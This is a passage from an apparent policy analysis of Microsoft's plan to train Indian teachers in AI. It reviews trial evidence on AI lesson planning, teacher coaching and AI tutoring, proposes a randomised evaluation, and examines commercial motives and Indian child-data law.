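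Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Surprisingly, this saved them 24% of their planning time. They may have used it for lessons they would otherwise have written from scratch, which take longest to plan. The researchers also asked both the Aila group and the comparison group not to take new materials from Oak's website. Comparison teachers who normally relied on the site may have planned more slowly than usual, which would exaggerate the saving.

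In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by. Saving time didn't always shorten the working day, because many teachers in the ChatGPT trial spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching tasks. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had added to their work.

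Judging materials without seeing them used can also miss what happens in the lesson. Alp Sungu, Benjamin Lira and Angela Duckworth tested an AI assistant in a randomised trial with nearly 200 Turkish teachers. The median conversation was only two prompts long (Pedro, 2026, *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*). Pupils whose teachers had the assistant became slightly less motivated. The researchers suspect that the lessons lost some of the teachers' own voice, or that the teachers had thought less about them.

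The pupils whose teachers had been weaker before the trial lost the most motivation, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. In the Aila trial, new and less confident teachers benefited most. The two groups are not quite the same, but the teachers who save the most time may also be those who most need practice in planning lessons themselves.

It is too early to know whether this kind of training and software helps teachers. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found over 800 academic papers on AI in schools, but only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. It found no high-quality causal studies on students in American schools and very few on teachers.

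### Do short courses change teaching?

There are many more trials of ordinary teacher training, and their results are a warning for any programme that counts attendance.

Prashant Loyalka and colleagues tested China's national training programme on 600 mathematics teachers in *Does Teacher Training Actually Work?* (2019). They randomly assigned teachers to the training alone, the training with follow-up, the training with a check on what they had learned, or no training. After a year, none of the three versions had improved teaching or pupils' results. Teachers found the content too theoretical and the delivery too passive, which seems to be why adding follow-up didn't help.

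In a South African trial, pupils made more progress in reading when their teachers' training was more practical. *How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (Jacobus Cilliers and colleagues, 2020) compares two groups of primary teachers who received the same daily lesson plans and reading materials. One group attended central training sessions, while the other had regular visits from a coach who watched them teach and gave advice. Both groups' pupils became better readers, but the coached teachers' pupils improved about twice as much. Coached teachers were also more likely to split the class into small groups, which gave each child more practice.

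Coaching is expensive, so in *Can Virtual Replace In-Person Coaching?* (2022), Cilliers and another team compared coaches who visited schools with coaches who contacted teachers through tablets. After three years, the visits had improved pupils' spoken English and their reading. Virtual coaching had a smaller effect on spoken English and none on English reading. The tablets worked well enough, but the researchers concluded that teachers got more support from coaches who came in person and felt more accountable to them.

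Governments rarely train teachers in the ways that work best. Anna Popova and colleagues (2022) examined 139 large government programmes in 14 countries. Compared with programmes that had succeeded in trials, these gave teachers fewer chances to practise new skills and less follow-up once they were back in class.

Microsoft would need about 8,000 mentors to give two million teachers the level of support in the Karnataka study. That is a lot of people for a company to hire, but the government may already have them. India has nearly 70,000 cluster resource centres, which support small groups of neighbouring schools and hold regular meetings for their teachers. If the two million teachers were divided equally among the centres, each centre would have about 29 to follow up. Dennison and colleagues suggest working through these centres, but also say this system's training is uneven in quality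 and often remote from teachers' daily work.

### What gets lost in a cascade

Large school systems often use cascade training, in which experts train a small group of master trainers, who train others, until the course reaches ordinary teachers. It is cheap and fast. If each person trains 20 others, 250 experts can reach 100,000 teachers in two rounds.

The course tends to get worse as each group of trainers teaches the next. Suppose a master trainer spends a week learning to use AI for lesson planning but has only a day to teach it. She will probably keep the slides and definitions and cut the practice, which takes longest. The trainers she teaches may never have used the tool in a real lesson, so they can't answer questions that the slides don't cover. They may also pass on mistakes. These losses would compound. If each round preserved 80% of the useful content, to use a made-up figure,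 only about half would be left after three rounds.

In AI training, instruction on how to check the output is the part most likely to disappear. Anyone can repeat a demonstration in which Copilot writes a quiz, but showing teachers how to find a wrong answer in that quiz requires a trainer who knows the subject and has seen the tool fail.

Jason Kerwin and Rebecca Thornton (2021) tested two versions of a Ugandan literacy programme. Pupils' reading improved greatly when the organisation that designed the programme trained and supported teachers itself. In a cheaper version, government tutors took over much of this work, and the reading gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The cheaper version also had fewer support visits and materials, so adding a layer of trainers between the organisation and teachers may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

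Cascade training can work if the trainers in the middle have used the method themselves. In the Indian state of Haryana, the nonprofit Pratham trained government supervisors to group children by reading level instead of by age. The supervisors taught children this way for two to three weeks before they trained any teachers, and then visited the schools to help. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2017) found in a randomised trial that pupils' reading improved. Pratham had earlier trained teachers in Bihar and Uttarakhand in similar methods, but training alone had little effect there because most teachers went back to teaching the textbook to the whole class.

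A recorded Microsoft course avoids cascade training, since every teacher sees the same lesson. But nobody visits their classrooms afterwards. The programme's AI Ambassadors could do that, as long as they have used AI in their own teaching for a few weeks.

### Trials of AI training for teachers

The largest completed trial of AI training for teachers took place in five European countries in 2022–23. The project, Artificial Intelligence for and by Teachers (AI4T), offered volunteer teachers an online course, webinars and, in some countries, face-to-face sessions. The French version took about 14.5 hours. Except in Luxembourg, the organisers chose at random which schools would start first and which would wait.

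Teachers who took the course rated their own knowledge of AI about half a standard deviation higher than teachers still waiting to take it, according to Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues (2024) in *Comparative European Evaluation Report*. This comparison covers France, Italy and Slovenia, the countries with enough teachers to make it. Gains were smaller on true-or-false questions about how AI works, and in France the gain could have been due to chance. *Fostering AI literacy in education*, a smaller controlled study of 60 secondary school teachers, also found that training increased their knowledge.

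But the AI4T course did not make teachers find AI more useful or less worrying, and it had only a "limited impact" on how much they used it, according to AI4T's summary (2024). Only 31% of French participants were satisfied with its practical value for their work. Microsoft's courses spend more time on everyday tasks, so they may do more to change what teachers do. The AI4T trial also coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, when teachers still waiting for the course were hearing about AI from other sources.

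No completed trial has shown whether training makes teachers better at catching AI's mistakes, although they seem to need help. In a Greek experiment, teachers were more likely to leave a grading mistake uncorrected when it came from an AI system than when the same mistake seemed to come from a person, one of the researchers wrote in the newspaper To Vima.

*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes the same team's design for a trial of an eight-week AI course for 1,200 teachers. Half start at once while the rest wait. In the last three weeks, half of those on the course learn to check AI's work, while the others learn about other digital tools. In a second trial, *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), about 1,200 teachers get an AI platform, but only half are offered advice and reminders on using it well. Both trials were due to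 end in June 2026, but their results do not seem to be out yet.

Microsoft could copy the Greek waiting list at little cost. It can't train two million teachers at once, so it could randomly choose which schools go first and compare them with those still waiting.

*Teaching with AI*, from the research organisation AIR, describes a randomised trial of AI training modules that AIR is preparing for US public schools in 2026–27. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes an English trial of training on Microsoft's own product. From February to May 2027, some college departments will get a short online guide to Copilot, while others carry on as usual. The researchers will compare planning time and the quality of materials, and will observe some lessons. Teachers without the guide may still use AI, so any difference should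 show what the guidance adds to having the tool.

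## Do students learn more when AI is used in their schools?

Students can learn more with AI when a teacher plans and leads the sessions. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, such sessions raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation in two months or less. In two American trials, where students had an AI tutor but often ignored it or did less of their other coursework, the effects were much smaller or negative. All four trials tested students' own use of AI, but many of the teachers Microsoft trains will use it only to prepare lessons. A Turkish trial closer to that situation found no overall gain in test scores.

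### Teacher-led sessions in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial of Google's AI model, Gemini, in maths lessons in Sierra Leone. Google ran the trial with Fab AI, an organisation that works on education technology for poorer countries. The Nigerian trial used Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates that trial for the World Bank.

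| | Sierra Leone, 2025 | Nigeria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 at 12 schools, of whom 1,423 took both tests | 1,328 at nine schools, of whom 759 took the final test |
| Age | 13 and older | About 15 |
| Length | Eight weeks, with two 45-minute lessons a week | Six weeks, with two 90-minute sessions a week |
| Who led the sessions | Maths teachers with one day of training | Teachers with three days of training |
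| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | No extra sessions |
| Gain | 0.26 standard deviations in maths | 0.24 standard deviations in English |

In Sierra Leone, lessons with Gemini replaced part of the ordinary timetable, so both groups spent the same time on maths. The teacher introduced the topic and gave students a prompt she had written in advance. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, before the class discussed what they had learned. The teachers used a Gemini feature called Guided Learning, which mostly responds with questions. Only about 2% of its messages gave a solution outright.

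The estimate of 0.26 is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also evaluating its own product, although an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Each school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, help that few Indian government schools could expect.

Students who were already good at maths gained most. If gains rose in a straight line with earlier maths ability, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a student the same distance below it gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, stronger and better-off students benefited more. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading is one barrier, which would be a serious problem in Indian classes where many children struggle to read a chatbot's reply.

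The Nigerian result is the best evidence for Copilot itself, but the trial has larger weaknesses. Only students in the AI group got extra English lessons, up to 18 hours of them. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher does little in groups of about 30, but they did not test this. A third group with the same extra lessons and no AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the AI.

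Many students also missed the final test. About 64% of those offered the sessions took it, compared with 50% of the rest. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it depended a good deal on one large school. Without that school, the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. More encouragingly, the AI group did 0.21 standard deviations better in the schools' regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

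Both teams also convert their results into years of schooling, getting 1.2 to 1.7 years in Sierra Leone and 1.5 to 2 in Nigeria. These figures are large because students in poorer countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. They don't mean students covered two years of English in six weeks. De Simone and colleagues also project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions. That assumes the last session would help as much as the first, which seems very unlikely.

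### Indian trials of older software

India has good trials of learning software that does not use generative AI. In a study by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues (2019), 619 students in Delhi entered a lottery for free places at after-school centres. The winners spent half of each session on software that matched exercises to their level and the other half in small groups with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, they scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the students who lost the lottery. As in Nigeria, the winners also got more teaching time, so the software may explain only part of the gain.

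*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports on a trial in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, a free website with lessons and exercises. The trial tested whether more structured support would make students use the site more and better, and the paper's title calls the resulting gains "massive". Boarding schools have an advantage here because students are on site in the evenings and staff can supervise their practice.

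### When students ignore the tutor

Students in Tennessee had an AI tutor for up to two years but mostly did not use it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed about 2,500 students at 18 middle schools who needed extra help in maths. They randomly chose which grades in each school would practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Teachers or specialists led the daily small-group sessions, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes.

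Maths scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every student tried Khan Academy's AI tutor, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students didn't use it noticeably more.

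The trial's main weakness is that it can't isolate the AI tutor's effect. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, prefers a higher estimate of 0.14, for students who took part for a full year. That is a fair estimate of what the whole package can do for students who stay in it, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor contributed anything.

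An AI tutor may even have done harm at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 lower, though the evidence was weaker. Students with the tutor were also much less active on the course website, so they may have used the tutor in place of work that would have taught them more. But course grades often include marks for participation, so lower grades don't necessarily mean that students learned that much less.

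University students did better in a trial where instructors designed the AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Teachers in Sierra Leone also planned how their students would use AI, and made it the main activity of the lesson. In Tennessee, students had to decide for themselves when to ask for help. The trials differ in many other ways, but this contrast is a good reason to teach teachers how to build a lesson around an AI tutor.

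### Explaining the work or doing it

Strong evidence on AI in education is scarce but growing. In their November 2026 update of a Stanford University review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies that could reliably show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, in a collection of 1,686 papers. Of the 52, 42 tested tools for students and 12 tested tools for educators, with two counted in both groups. Most of the newer studies took place in colleges and universities. None shows whether gains last beyond the short term.

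The review distinguishes between AI that supports learning and AI that produces work. A Class 8 pupil who asks a chatbot to explain why ice floats and then quiz her is using it to support her learning. If she asks it to write her homework answer, it produces the work for her. The same tool can do both, so a school can't make AI safe for learning just by choosing the right product.

Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, students on an American maths platform began to spend less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to copy. They then did worse on the text problems in supervised tests, relative to the ones with graphs. Students had probably let the chatbot do some of their practice. In a Brazilian experiment, undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but scored lower on a surprise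 test of the ideas in it.

The results for learning support are better but mixed. Students in several studies learned more with AI explanations or practice, while others did no better than with ordinary materials. It also isn't clear whether a tutor should hold back the answer. Turkish high school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did worse in a later exam than those with a tutor that gave hints. But American college students learned more when they got the answer and an explanation straight away than when they had to work through hints first, so the explanation may matter more than the delay.

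Clear guidance from a teacher could help students learn more when they use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which guided use of AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use made almost no difference. Gains that large are unusual and may not carry over to a school year.

Some more optimistic summaries are unreliable because they combine weak studies. All 39 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) in a recent audit reported that AI improved learning, but the auditors found serious flaws in this research, according to *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026). Still, the economist David Deming, who started the year worried that AI without guardrails harms learning, is somewhat more hopeful after reading more than 75 studies, most of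 them randomised trials, according to his article *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026).

### From a teacher's course to a pupil's learning

Microsoft's training can improve learning only if teachers learn something from the course and change how they work. Those changes then have to improve their lessons enough that pupils learn more. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but none of the trials here covers all of them.

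| Link | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From a course to a teacher's practice | AI4T, in Europe | Teachers knew more about AI but hardly used it more |
| From using AI to better lesson materials | Two trials in England | Teachers saved time, and quality did not fall |
| From a teacher's own use of AI to pupils' learning | Turkey | No overall change in scores, and lower motivation |
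| From teacher-led use by pupils to their learning | Sierra Leone and Nigeria | Gains of about a quarter of a standard deviation |

The Turkish trial of an AI assistant is most relevant to teachers who use AI only to prepare, because teachers given the assistant mainly used it to write teaching materials. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* says the trial covered 2,816 students in 14 schools. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports that students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI, so they were not simply reacting to the idea of it.

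Average test scores did not change significantly, but they fell among students of teachers who had been below average before the trial. Teachers mostly accepted the AI's materials with few changes. Walker and colleagues compare these teachers to students who let a chatbot do their work. The trial doesn't prove that their light editing caused the lower scores. If it did, a course that taught teachers to question and rewrite AI output could prevent some of the damage. The Turkish trial tested a tool, not a course, so it can't show whether training would help.

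AI can also help during or after a lesson. De Simone and colleagues cite an American study in which tutors received suggestions from AI while they taught. Their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Walker and colleagues describe another American trial, in which teachers received AI summaries of how pupils were doing on assignments. Pupils then completed more assignments, but class scores did not improve.

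The trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria don't show that training teachers raises scores either. In Sierra Leone, teachers in both groups took the same one-day course, and many taught classes in both groups. If the course had improved their ordinary lessons, students in both groups would have benefited, and the comparison would not have shown it. In Nigeria, the training was combined with extra English, computers and ready-made prompts, so the effect of the training alone is unknown.

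Both trials also relied on equipment that most Indian government schools lack. The Sierra Leone trial had one device for every two students, and the World Bank's researchers chose Nigerian schools that already had computer laboratories. The results are weak evidence of how AI would affect learning in Classes 3 to 5, where pupils are several years younger than the students in the trials.

### A trial for India

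Microsoft and a state government could test the whole chain in one school year. Suppose 600 schools sign up for the training. Researchers would test pupils in maths and science at the start of Class 7 and then randomly divide the schools into three groups of 200:

- In one group, teachers take Microsoft's online course before the year begins.
- In another, they take the same course, and an AI Ambassador watches them teach once a month and gives advice.
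- The remaining schools wait a year for the course.

Teachers in all three groups could use Copilot or any other AI tool, so the comparison would show what the training adds. Choosing whole schools at random, instead of individual teachers, would make trained teachers less likely to pass their new methods on to colleagues in the comparison group.

Researchers would need to measure each step between training teachers and pupils learning more. They could test what teachers had learned by giving them an AI-written lesson plan with five planted mistakes and counting how many they found. Teachers would keep a planning diary for one week each term. Observers who did not know which group a school was in would visit lessons unannounced. At the end of the year, pupils would take a paper test without AI, which independent examiners would write and mark. Pupils would also answer questions about their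 interest in the subject.

With 40 pupils tested in each school, such a trial would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups. This assumes that a fifth of the variation in scores is between schools and that pupils' earlier scores explain half of the variation. A gain of 0.1 is a reasonable benchmark because De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in poorer countries in which that was the median effect. The 600 schools would be only 0.3% of the institutions Microsoft wants to reach.

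The true effect could easily be smaller, because it shrinks at each step between training teachers and improving pupils' learning. Suppose the course persuades an extra 20% of teachers to change their lessons, and their pupils gain 0.1 standard deviations. The average gain across all pupils would be just 0.02, and researchers would need about 25 times as many schools to detect it as they would to detect a gain of 0.1. The diaries, planted mistakes and lesson visits would therefore be essential. If pupils' scores did not change, these records could show whether teachers had ignored the training or had used it in ways that made no difference to pupils.

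## What does Microsoft gain, and what are the objections?

Microsoft stands to gain teachers and pupils who are used to Copilot, and goodwill from governments that buy its cloud services. The training can be useful, but Microsoft has a reason to teach its own tools first. The most pressing concern is pupils' data. Most of India's legal protections for children's data take effect in May 2027, and the contract terms that Microsoft now offers American school districts do not cover Indian schools.

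### Donations and sales under one roof

Microsoft runs the programme through Elevate, a unit that combines its "technology support, donations, and sales" for schools, community colleges and nonprofits (Microsoft, 2025). The company called this a "new business" and promised to reinvest a share of its profits in nonprofit programmes. Elevate also campaigns for public policies that promote AI education. The organisation that gives a school free courses may therefore later try to sell it licences.

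Microsoft pledged to donate more than $4 billion through Elevate over five years, in cash and in AI and cloud technology. Entrepreneur India's *Microsoft Plans to Invest USD 4 Billion for AI Education* (2025) pointed out that the company did not specify how much would be cash. The split matters because a school could spend a cash grant on books or another company's software, while a donated subscription probably costs Microsoft much less than its list price and brings in a new user.

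The company's commercial plans for India are much larger. In December 2025 Microsoft committed $17.5 billion for 2026 to 2029, on top of the $3 billion it announced that January. The money is for data centres, training and the running costs of a business with more than 22,000 Indian employees. Microsoft did not say how much would go to training. In August 2026 it opened its largest Indian data centre hub, in Hyderabad, with the Adani Group and HDFC Bank among the early users. Microsoft is already India's largest cloud provider, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Unveils Its Biggest India Data Center Hub Amid AI Boom* (2026).

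Microsoft also sells to governments. The labour ministry runs e-Shram, its register of informal workers, on Microsoft's cloud and uses the company's AI to match people with jobs. A popular teacher programme could help Microsoft win similar work from education departments. Two months before the programme began, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, praised Microsoft's December investment as a whole, saying it showed India's rise as a reliable technology partner.

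### What is free and what costs money

Microsoft named no products or prices in its Indian launch release, but its worldwide offers suggest what a school would get free and what it might later have to buy.

| Product | Cost to a school |
|---|---|
| Online courses and the AI literacy credential | Free |
| Copilot Chat, the basic chatbot, on a school account | No extra charge |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also works with a user's own files and emails | $18 per user a month, the academic price Microsoft announced in October 2025 |
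| Microsoft Classroom, due to open for testing in early 2027 | No extra charge with certain Microsoft 365 plans |

Microsoft Classroom will put assignments, grades, class notebooks and Teach, the lesson-planning tool, in one place. Microsoft (2026) announced it on 11 November, and Indian teachers can't use it yet. It will come with the A2, A3, A5 and A7 plans "at no additional cost". The list does not include A1, the plan Microsoft has long given schools free, so a school on A1 may have to switch plans to get Classroom.

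Selling Copilot to teachers would bring in little money by Microsoft's standards. If 5% of the two million teachers had paid subscriptions at $18 a month, Microsoft would earn about $22 million a year. The real figure would probably be lower, since Indian prices often are. That might not cover the cost of training all two million, which would be about $34 million a year at Project Shiksha's rate. The programme makes more commercial sense if it helps Microsoft sell to whole school systems, or if pupils who grow up with Copilot want it at work.

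### What rivals offer

Indian teachers have plenty of free alternatives. Google includes its Gemini assistant in the free version of its software for schools, and has the training agreements with Maharashtra and Bihar. In August 2025 OpenAI, working with the education ministry and other bodies, promised about 500,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian teachers and students within six months. That November it began offering everyone in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans.

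Indian organisations also compete for teachers' time. India Education Diary's *Bharti Airtel Foundation Marks Teachers' Day with TheTeacherApp Reaching ~3 Lakh Users* (2026) reports that the foundation's training app for teachers has about 300,000 users. That is roughly seven times the membership of Microsoft's worldwide educator network in July. In November, a foundation at IIT Madras and its partner BodhBridge opened free online training to pupils and teachers, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras Pravartak & BodhBridge launch free online training programs* (2026).

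This competition is good for schools, because a company that charged too much or taught badly would lose teachers to the others. It also explains why Microsoft is in a hurry. Once a state has trained its teachers on Gemini and given them all Google accounts, it has little reason to do the same with Copilot.

### Should a supplier train public teachers?

A company that trains teachers on its own product may leave out better or cheaper ones, and teachers may take its advice as neutral because it comes through a public body. Microsoft's courses cover general skills such as checking output, but its trainer's slides for NCERT were mostly about Microsoft products. Macmillan, the publisher that offers these courses to Indian schools, has also released AI material with Microsoft, according to The Week.

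Supporters can fairly reply that the skills transfer. A teacher who learns to write a precise prompt in Copilot can easily do the same in Gemini. Teachers also need a product to practise on, and a course that named none would be hard to follow. NCERT's slides quote Parimala H V, the Bengaluru science teacher who tried Shiksha copilot, as saying it "could be very useful for new teachers". But the Turkish trial suggests that weaker teachers may need the most help to use such tools well.

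The argument that the state has nobody else to do the training is less convincing. In 2024, Kerala's education technology agency, KITE, set out to give about 80,000 secondary teachers a three-day course in AI tools, using its own trainers. Kerala had a head start because its government schools have long used free, open-source software and KITE regularly trains their teachers. Few other states have anything comparable, and for the rest, a Microsoft course is better than waiting years for a public one, provided the state chooses what the course covers.

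One program in the United States gives a teachers' union control of the training. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, pledged $23 million over five years to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025), the money pays for a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, which plans to support 400,000 educators. The pledge comes to about $58 per educator.

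The academy has three competing funders, so it has less reason than Microsoft to teach only one product. The money doesn't seem to have made the union reluctant to criticise AI companies. In May 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils, according to the AFT. By September the union had also negotiated privacy terms with Microsoft.

Microsoft has not announced a similar role for Indian teachers' unions. All the partners it named at the launch are government bodies. These bodies can also protect teachers' interests, but they are under pressure to show that many people have completed AI training.

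### What if the free terms change?

Schools that come to rely on free software may later have to pay for it or make do with fewer features or less storage. In August 2024 Microsoft withdrew A1 Plus, a free plan for schools that included the desktop versions of Word and Excel. It has also limited schools' free storage, as Google had in 2022. In India, the first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go were due to expire in November 2026.

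How easily a school could leave Microsoft would depend on which products it had come to use. Paid Copilot for 15 teachers would cost $3,240 a year at the American academic price. Many government schools could not afford that, but their teachers could switch to a free chatbot and take their lesson plans with them, because the plans are only documents. Moving three years of assignments, marks and feedback out of Microsoft Classroom would be much harder, especially in the middle of a school year.

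Suppliers can also change terms other than price. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* that Google told American school districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. At the start of December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. Google is the largest supplier of education technology to American schools, so many districts would find it hard to refuse its terms.

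Indian states can protect themselves fairly cheaply. They could keep teachers' best materials on DIKSHA, in formats that any program can open, and ask for a written promise of a year's notice before any free service ends. They could also use Bodhan AI's open models instead, although somebody has to pay to run those too.

### What Indian law requires for pupils' data

Teachers can prepare lessons with AI without sharing anything about their pupils. The risk begins when they paste in names, marks or essays, or when pupils have their own accounts. Amelia Vance, who runs an American privacy centre, suggests that a teacher seeking help for a pupil with dyslexia should leave out his name and ask for reading goals for "a 5th grader with dyslexia" (Klein). This habit would prevent many problems and is quick to teach.

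India's main data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, treats everyone under 18 as a child. Under section 9, an organisation needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian before it processes a child's personal data (Gaur, 2026, *Protecting children in the digital age*). It may not track children, monitor their behaviour, target them with advertising or use their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules on children is 200 crore rupees, about 22 million US dollars.

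Microsoft's study agent is for students aged 13 and older, but an Indian pupil would need a parent's consent to use it until they turned 18, unless an exemption applied.

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), set out the details. If a 14-year-old wants an account with an AI tutor, the company must check that the person claiming to be her parent is an identifiable adult. It can use reliable details it already holds, details the adult supplies, or a digital token from a service such as DigiLocker, the government's online document wallet. The consent rule does not spell out any check that the adult is the child's parent, so an adult cousin might be able to consent instead.

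Gaur doubts that consent will protect children much, even when a real parent gives it. He argues that many parents approve requests mechanically, without knowing how platforms use data. Parents seem especially likely to do this when a school asks, because they may worry that their child will miss lessons if they refuse.

Schools are exempt from the consent requirement and the ban on tracking. The official wording, reproduced by DPDP Wiki, limits the exemption to "tracking and behavioural monitoring" for a school's educational activities or the safety of its pupils. A school therefore would not need parents' consent to record who had missed three assignments. It is less clear whether it would need consent to give pupils chatbot accounts. Storyboard18's *DPDP Rules carve out key exemptions* describes the exemption more broadly, as covering data for academic activities as well as tracking. The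 rule against harming a child's well-being applies to schools in either case.

Microsoft also falls outside the exemption because it is not an educational institution. When it handles data only on a school's instructions, the school remains responsible under the Act and needs a contract with Microsoft. If a pupil opens a personal Copilot account at home, Microsoft itself would have to get a parent's consent.

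### When the protection begins

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The government published the rules in November 2025 but gave organisations 18 months to prepare. The main provisions take effect on 14 May 2027, according to *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, though Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* puts the date a day earlier. In January 2026 MeitY proposed shortening the preparation period (S.S. Rana & Co., *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline*, 2026), but Sharma's article, from September, still gives May 2027.

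Until then, schools mostly depend on rules from 2011, which require reasonable security for sensitive data such as passwords and health records. These rules have no special protections for children and do not treat school marks as sensitive. The programme will have run for almost 15 months before the main duties begin.

The Data Protection Board, which is meant to enforce the Act, is not ready either. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but had still not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). MeitY has six months to fill the posts before the main duties begin, but a new board will need time to hire staff and deal with its first complaints.

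### The American standard and its critics

American schools can now get stronger contractual promises from Microsoft. On 9 September 2026, the company and the AFT announced an AI Safety & Privacy Standard with ten protections. Since 1 November, school districts have been able to add it to their agreements with Microsoft without renegotiating the rest. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the agreement and seek damages.

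Under the standard, student data includes not just names and grades but also prompts, keystrokes and eye movements that could reasonably identify a pupil, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). Microsoft may not sell this data, and may not use it to train AI models except for a narrow safety purpose. The company must report data breaches within 72 hours. The standard also bans "companions", chatbots that simulate a personal relationship with a pupil.

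One gap concerns data about how people use the tools, which Microsoft may use to "improve products", although not to train models, once it has removed identifying details. Sparks notes that AI can often identify someone from scattered details. For example, a pupil's essay about a holiday in Maine could identify a family when combined with a teacher's request for a letter about a divorce that followed the same trip.

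Josh Golin, who runs the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed the privacy terms but thought they avoided the main question of whether pupils should use AI at school at all. In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), he also objected that schools, rather than regulators, would have to enforce the contract. He is right that few schools have the staff to audit Microsoft. But his claim that there is "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively goes too far, given the results from Sierra Leone and Nigeria.

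In early December Microsoft added a guide for parents that explains how its AI tools work and what controls schools have. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called the new standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not address AI's effects on learning and well-being. Justin Spelhaug, the president of Microsoft Elevate, accepted part of this concern, telling Keierleber that AI can hold pupils back when schools use it casually, without oversight from teachers. About two dozen of the roughly 13,000 US school districts had expressed interest in the standard by then. Anthropic has also adopted it.

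The two largest US school districts have gone further than any contract by restricting pupils' use of AI. New York City announced a one-year moratorium at the start of September. Keierleber says it covers elementary and middle schools, while Sparks says it also covers most high schools. Within days, Los Angeles restricted AI for pupils of all ages.

Both policies are about pupils, so neither is an argument against training teachers. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's teachers' union, supports the moratorium but wants teachers who already know AI to examine the tools before the city considers lifting it. Microsoft similarly promises to train teachers in India before AI tools enter classrooms.

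### Which safeguards apply in India?

Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, offers the standard to "every school district in the United States" and does not mention other countries. Indian schools have to rely on the new law and Microsoft's ordinary terms.

| Safeguard | American districts that adopt the standard | Indian schools |
|---|---|---|
| No training of AI on pupils' data | In the contract | In Microsoft's usual terms for school accounts |
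| Limits on tracking pupils | In the contract | By law from May 2027, with an exemption for schools |
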